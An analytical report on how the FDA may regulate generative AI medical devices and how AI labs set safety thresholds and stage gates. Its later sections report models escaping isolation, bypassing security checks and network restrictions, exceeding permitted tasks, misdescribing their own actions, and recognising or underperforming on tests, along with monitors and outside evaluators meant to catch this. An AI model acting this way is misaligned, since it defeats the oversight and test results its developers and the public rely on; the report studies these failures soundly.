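The FDA described the difficulty with intended use in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. A model trained to recognize tumor tissue in a biopsy image might also work on other tissues and other kinds of image. Unless the maker controls this, the agency may struggle to establish where the intended use ends and how risky the device is. A change control plan has to keep the intended use the same, and nobody can check whether an update does so if the intended use was unclear from the start. The British regulator MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* similarly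 warns that AI systems may have abilities beyond those their makers validated.

The maker can also change a generative device without altering the model, by rewording the prompt (the standing instructions sent with every question), adding documents for the model to consult, or adjusting the guardrails that block unsafe answers. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that such changes may be difficult to specify fully in advance.

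"Locked" therefore means less than it did for the intensive care alarm, and a generative model can vary its answers even when nobody has changed anything. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) points out that the FDA's latest paper on the subject leaves out the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms.

Variable answers also complicate testing. Suppose a maker runs a triage chatbot once on each of 100 emergencies, and it sends 90 of the patients to the emergency department. It may fail on the same ten patients every time, or it may fail one time in ten on every patient. If the failures are random, running it twice and acting on the more cautious answer would cut missed emergencies from 10% to about 1%. A second run would not help if the chatbot always fails on the same ten patients. The maker can distinguish these cases only by running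 the chatbot repeatedly on each patient, and ten runs on each of 100 patients still provide evidence about only 100 patients.

The most serious difficulty is the device maker's dependence on the supplier of the foundation model. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change the device by replacing the model, without the maker's involvement. The maker may also know little about the model. In 2024, FDA advisers recommended that makers report error rates and hallucination rates (how often the model invents things), but noted that this may be difficult for a device built on someone else's model.

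### The status of the FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about these problems. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

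Lawyers and consultants disagree about that authority. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for testing before approval fit existing processes and only those for monitoring afterward may need new powers. The Mondaq article on the paper's terminology concludes that the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

The comment period closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Before then, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, had told the news outlet STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance". The FDA does not appear to have issued any since, and doing so may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled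 Medical Devices* (2026) compares the new discussion paper with the FDA's 2019 paper on learning software, which led to guidance only after several years. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case and authorized the first change control plans in 2020.

### Independence and the cost of an error

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. The first is what the device does, which has four levels: it informs without directing anyone, directs somebody to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. For the intensive care software, these might be displaying a risk score, telling a nurse to raise the patient's oxygen, raising it once the nurse approves, and raising it without approval. The second axis is the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output.

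*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain carries a lot, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

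A chatbot can also move along the first axis during a conversation if it begins with general facts and ends by telling the patient what to do. The FDA would therefore assess realistic conversations from start to finish. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer would not make it less directive.

Lenz compares the axis of independence to the probability of harm in ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. The comparison is only partly right, because independence affects whether somebody can catch an error, but not how often the device makes one. If an advisory tool is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians catch half of its errors, 5% of patients still get the wrong care. An autonomous tool that is wrong in 1% of cases would do less harm. The axes can help the FDA decide how much evidence to ask for, but somebody still has to measure the error rate.

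Covington notes that the FDA has not stated what evidence it would expect in each region of the grid or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports the two axes in its comment letter but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that a small difference in a device's description could lead to much heavier requirements. The request is reasonable, because a stage gate works only if people can tell when a device has reached the next stage.

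The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as automatically riskier than software for clinicians. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The example is fair, but most patients can't judge whether medical advice is correct, so the FDA has good reason to presume higher risk when software tells a patient to act.

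### Exams for the whole device

The FDA suggests that makers assess a generative device somewhat as medical boards assess a doctor, by testing a range of abilities instead of every situation it might meet. The maker would test the finished product, including its prompt and guardrails, because a good score for the foundation model alone may not carry over. Innolitics lists ten elements for these benchmark tests, in four groups:

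| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication |
| Generalizability | Stable answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and performance across groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct, for agents only | Safe planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and asking a person before an irreversible step |

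The tests would penalize excessive caution as well as recklessness. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would fail them, even though it would never miss an emergency.

The maker would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, through methods ranging from stored records and shadow deployment to actors playing patients and prospective trials. An open-ended question may have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that for some products the FDA may want makers to test the clinician and the software as a team.

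A language model might grade the answers, provided it is independent of both the device maker and the developer of the foundation model. This would make large tests affordable, but two models can make the same mistakes, so clinicians would still have to check a sample of the grades.

Lenz mainly criticizes the FDA for not explaining how makers should derive the pass marks, without which a test can't block an update. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies general ability, and wants tests of particular tasks under defined conditions. That would suit staged autonomy better, since a gate has to permit or refuse a particular action. The two views are compatible if each of the FDA's elements gets its own pass mark for each task. The whole approach is still a proposal and has no track record.

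### Less certainty before approval

The FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval and, in exchange, ask the maker to repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. The agency asks whether other AI agents could do some of this monitoring, and how to test those agents.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population, can bankrupt a small company, and will miss failures that nobody predicted. The firm has lobbied for this policy since 2024 and sells related services, but the argument has merit for devices that change often.

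Relying on monitoring after release exposes patients to errors while the maker collects evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations. In a shadow deployment with 3,000 patients, clinicians could review every answer and find about 30 errors before any reached a patient. If the maker releases the chatbot instead and reviews a 10% sample, the same 30 errors reach patients and reviewers see about three. Monitoring after release is better for learning how patients respond to advice and whether a later update has caused harm, but it is a poor reason to skip a shadow deployment that could have found the errors first.

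Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows evidence collected after approval to settle some remaining questions, but the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because she considers present standards too loose. She holds vendors responsible for keeping their products working, but in her experience they don't always do so. Device makers have resisted uniform rules. In comments on an earlier FDA request, also covered by MedTech Dive, their trade group AdvaMed called for monitoring based on each device's risk and on existing quality systems.

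An FDA pilot called TEMPO is already testing a version of the exchange. It lets makers of selected digital health products sell them without prior authorization while collecting data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* confirms that the product is on the market without FDA authorization. The pilot's results could show whether monitoring finds problems quickly enough, if the FDA publishes failures as well as successes.

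### Master files for foundation models

To learn more about the underlying models, the FDA is considering a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would send the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data, known failures and guardrails, and about the developer's commitments to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its application, with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to drug regulation, in which a gel capsule manufacturer can disclose the capsule's ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company.

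The file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe, possibly without seeing the file. If the developer tells only the FDA that its model often misreads drug doses, a company that builds a prescribing tool on that model won't know to test for that error. The FDA also recognizes that developers may have little incentive to disclose anything. The most useful part for change control would be a binding promise to give notice of updates and keep old versions available. A device maker could also demand this promise in its contract with the developer.

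### Devices that take several steps

An agent that plans a task and uses other software can compound its mistakes. If each step is correct 99% of the time, a ten-step task is free of errors about 90% of the time and a twenty-step task about 82%, assuming errors are independent and uncorrected. A test of single answers would therefore overstate how reliably the agent completes a whole task.

The FDA asks how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standards an agent must meet. It has not proposed separate rules for agents. An agent that controls another device could count as a medical device, but agents that only coordinate appointments or write clinical notes may not.

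The US Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc's software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two statements probably rest on different definitions. The FDA's 2024 briefing counts a device as generative only if generative AI is integral to its output or function. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol operates underneath. This design makes change control easier, because the maker can replace the model without altering the medical rules.

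### A supplier replaces the model under a triage agent

Suppose a company sells a triage agent that runs on another company's model. Patients text their symptoms to the agent, which asks follow-up questions and then either sends them to the emergency department, books a same-day appointment or recommends care at home. The model's supplier announces that it will switch off the current model in 90 days and offers a successor.

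Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls for such changes, from a record in the maker's quality system to authorization before each change, with change control plans as one option. Under the present rules for those plans, the changes might divide as follows:

| Change | Could a plan have authorized it? | Tests to run |
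|---|---|---|
| The successor model does the same job | Perhaps, if the plan sets strict limits and pass marks | All benchmarks on the complete agent, then a shadow deployment |
| The maker rewords the prompt to suit the new model | Probably, within stated limits | All benchmarks again, since a small rewording can affect any answer |
| The maker adds the latest edition of a named medical guideline | Probably | Cases that the guideline affects, plus a sample of others |
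| The agent starts to accept photographs of rashes | Unlikely, because this adds a new kind of input and a new task | New image tests and a new application |
| The agent starts to prescribe antibiotics | No, because its intended use changes | New clinical evidence and a new application |

The first row is uncertain because the FDA wants plans to describe specific changes, and the maker couldn't have described a model that didn't exist yet. It could have described the limits instead: text only, adult patients, the same three recommendations and no new tools. The FDA would then be relying on the tests much more than it does when a maker retrains a model the agency has already reviewed.

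When the maker replaces the model, it has to check that the agent still books the right appointment, even if the booking software hasn't changed, because the new model may send that software different instructions. The maker doesn't have to retest parts that work independently of the model, such as message encryption.

Suppose the maker has a sealed test set of 2,000 cases, of which 400 are emergencies. The agent sends 380 of the 400 to the emergency department with the old model and 384 with the new one, which catches 12 that the old model missed and misses eight that it caught. Sensitivity rises by one percentage point, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 3.2. If the non-inferiority margin is two points, the new model passes.

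But the new version also sends 320 of the 1,600 other patients to the emergency department, twice as many as before. If the agent handles 10,000 patients a year and 200 of them have emergencies, the new version would cause about 980 more needless visits a year. The maker therefore rejects this version and rewords the prompt to make the agent less cautious. It must also repeat the emergency tests, since a less cautious agent may miss more emergencies.

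The usual plan doesn't cover what happens if no version passes within 90 days. The maker of the intensive care alarm can keep the old version in use, but the triage company loses its old model when the supplier retires it. The company needs a contract that keeps the old model running, or a second supplier whose model it has already tested. Without either, it must have nurses approve every recommendation or shut the agent down. The FDA should want to see that arrangement before it authorizes the plan.

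The supplier might also change the model without notice. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed set of cases every night. This could reveal a replaced model by the next morning, whereas reviewers who sample real cases might need weeks to notice. The maker would first have to measure how much the answers normally vary from night to night. It should also bar the supplier from training on the test cases, which pass through the supplier's servers, because a later model could otherwise score well by having memorized them. Fixed cases won't reveal changes in the patients, so the maker still needs clinicians to review real conversations.

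### Agents that change themselves

Some researchers want clinical agents to improve through their own experience. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 studies, mostly on agents for medical imaging, and sorts agents into three levels of autonomy. At Level 1, the agent makes suggestions and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, it divides a task into steps and uses tools, but a clinician reviews the output before anybody acts on it. At Level 3, it would run the whole process, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling follow-up, and call a person only for exceptions.

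They found no system that fully achieves Level 3 and call self-improvement in the clinic an aspiration. The levels describe kinds of agent but do not include conditions for moving from one level to the next, so they are not yet a scheme for staged autonomy.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the easiest way to make an agent more capable is to connect it to more records, tools and specialist models, rather than to enlarge the model itself. This is plausible, but a plan that covers only retraining would miss such changes. An agent that connects itself to a new database, or saves a note about how it handled the last patient, may treat the next patient differently without being retrained. The plan would therefore have to cover the agent's memory and tools as well as its model.

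Learning from patient outcomes is also risky because a warning that helps prevent harm can look like a false alarm. An agent that updates itself after every case could make this mistake and act on it long before a reviewer noticed.

Zhu and colleagues also discuss "clinical gyms", simulated hospitals in which agents can practice before they meet a patient. A maker could let its agent learn there, freeze a copy, test that copy on sealed cases and release it under a plan. The agent would then change by periodic retraining, which regulators already know how to review, but it would learn more slowly. Each new copy would still need a shadow deployment before it advised patients, because a simulated hospital can't reproduce everything that happens in a real one.

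## Do AI laboratories use stages and thresholds for their own models?

The supplier's new model didn't need approval like the FDA's before its release, so the company that sells the triage agent has to test it thoroughly. In place of such approval, the largest AI laboratories have written their own rules, which set thresholds for extra safeguards and, increasingly, stages for widening access.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

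Under the rules described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability in its models: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

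AI laboratories usually set thresholds for how much damage a model could do, so a high score triggers restrictions. In a predetermined change control plan, the thresholds are for how well a device does its job, and a poor result blocks the update. A laboratory's threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, but someone still has to judge whether those safeguards work well enough, without a numerical cutoff.

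Laboratories also judge their own results. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and a trust that helps govern the company, while Google DeepMind used internal safety councils. These people may understand the models better than any regulator, but they belong to organizations that lose money when a release is late. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that relates its practices to Californian and European law. It acknowledged that some of these practices go beyond current legal requirements, so the public must rely on the company's own account of them.

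A laboratory can also rewrite its rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the policies set conditions for halting development and allowed for later revision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

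Under the new condition, the same model with the same weak safeguards could justify a pause when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors but not when it is level with them, even though their progress has no bearing on whether the model is safe. A device maker can't relax an authorized threshold this way. There is a reasonable argument for the condition, because if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may protect nobody.

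### Internal access withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's documents show how much it had decided in advance in 2026. In the first case, employees had limited, monitored use of a model that OpenAI designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. Once, it got past its isolation and posted results on a public site, although it had been told to report them only internally. Another time, it avoided a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

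OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior, so it suspended access. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around them.

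Before the trial, OpenAI had chosen to limit access, monitor the model and keep the ability to suspend it. The post does not specify how many incidents, or how severe an incident, would have required a suspension, or what detection rate the monitor had to reach before access could resume. OpenAI appears to have settled both questions as they arose.

The replay is also modest evidence because the model may act differently when a situation is rerun, so a replay without problems may be luck. OpenAI rated everything the monitor missed as low in severity, including a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI gave it a low rating partly for that reason, the rating was too lenient.

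The trial also left some approval decisions to individual users. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can examine what happened and let the model continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious, so it raises more false alarms. Users who dismiss dozens of them may stop checking what happened before letting the model continue. A company could reduce this risk by sending the most serious alerts to someone other than the user.

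### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had specified more in advance for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

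On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The model later scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts try the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. On September 1, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

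The first condition gives no number for "many," so applying it was partly a judgment. But OpenAI had specified the consequence in advance and carried it out, delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had already halted some training for two weeks, after agents running another of its models broke into an outside company's systems during a test. It did not restart its largest training run until August 28.

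OpenAI decided afterward what would count as enough protection. It planned to release Astra generally but give the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and later to more people who defend computer systems. In a test using prompts designed to trick the model into helping, the general version refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. But the company published no minimum refusal rate for Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% passed comfortably or narrowly.

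### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished bar

OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, a few weeks before its planned release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks and did not always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

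Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up on a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, which an average score across all abilities could have hidden. This trade-off resembles the one between false alarms and missed emergencies in the intensive care alarm.

OpenAI evidently had some standard in mind, but it wasn't one of the framework's capability thresholds. The framework's 2025 version lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories, for which the company was still developing tests. OpenAI therefore went further than those thresholds required when it gave up a planned launch. In November, it was still citing the model as one it had held back.

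A company can easily change a threshold it hasn't published. Suppose OpenAI had announced that a new model may exceed its permissions in at most 1% of test tasks, and no more often than the model it replaces. Outsiders would know how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short and could check whether the next version met the same rule. Without a published rule, OpenAI could release a slightly improved model next year under a slightly lower standard, and nobody outside the company would notice.

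### Models that recognize a test

A large language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, for example because the files look artificial or the task resembles a known benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a dangerous model look safe.

Suppose a model exceeds its permission in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tests it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 800 of 1,000 tests, it exceeds its permission in about eight of those and 20 of the other 200, for a measured rate of 2.8%. The model passes a gate that allows an observed rate of 3%, although its rate in use will be more than three times as high as the measured rate. More tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 2.8% but would not bring the estimate closer to 10%.

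Comparisons between versions also become unreliable. If the next version behaves identically but recognizes 950 of the 1,000 tests, its measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The problem would seem to have halved, when the model has only become better at recognizing tests. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which would keep it below a threshold such as Critical.

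Tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. The rates were 29.2% and 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra may have recognized OpenAI's tests, or the two sets of tests may have measured different behavior, and these results don't establish which. In either case, a gate that used only OpenAI's test would have given a much more favorable picture of Astra.

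In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set a threshold that blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can measure this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Training can also teach a model to leave out such remarks if the software that grades its work has access to the reasoning and penalizes them, so OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders.

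If a model rarely recognized that it was being tested, the tests would be more believable but still incomplete. Tests based on real failures, like those OpenAI built for its long-running model, are harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary work. A limited release with close monitoring provides even better evidence because the tasks are real, but mistakes then have real consequences.

### Safety cases before training

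A check before release comes too late if a model can do damage during training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers write a safety case, like the one California requires from robotaxi companies, explaining why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases.

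OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behavior that nobody predicted. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can rely much more on knowledge of how earlier designs failed.

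IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior executives would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. This would give more people the power to stop a run, although they all work for the company. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

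An incident eight days earlier had shown why a written rule needs a mechanism to enforce it. In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On September 20, an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. If the August rule covered this alert, the teams missed their deadline by around two hours.

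OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The September guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause is the better protection, because a fast control doesn't help until someone decides to use it.

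OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each advance. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As access widens, it depends more on the model's own behavior. This is a form of staged autonomy, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. At each review, reviewers decide whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, which leaves much more to their judgment than a non-inferiority margin does.

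### Outside evaluators

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine how it trains its models. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched a pledge by Anthropic to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On November 16, it signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe their work:

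| Organization | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Dangerous behavior that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether OpenAI's monitoring can recognize such behavior |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate and, in 2027, how their results affect release decisions |
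| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's second task is the most relevant to stage gates. A good test is of little use if the people deciding on a release can explain away a bad result. An outsider who watches those decisions could find out whether they do.

The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. They can speak freely only to employees the company has approved, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group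 Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Von Arx has the stronger argument on access to staff. OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors meet, and an employee who knows that a test was badly designed may be the only person who can tell them what to look for. The terms on publication are better. OpenAI may remove evidence from Apollo's reports because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Readers may still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. The assessors investigate and publish, but OpenAI still decides on releases, so the assessors have much less power over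 a model than the FDA has over a device.

### Thresholds shared between companies

Outside assessors can't remove the competitive pressure to weaken a threshold. By December 1, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each set level. For the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, a problem that Anthropic's revised policy doesn't solve.

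OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word of a text with *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, which is better.

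Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so a company could see a threshold approaching. But the score also depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores, and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels and what role governments would have.
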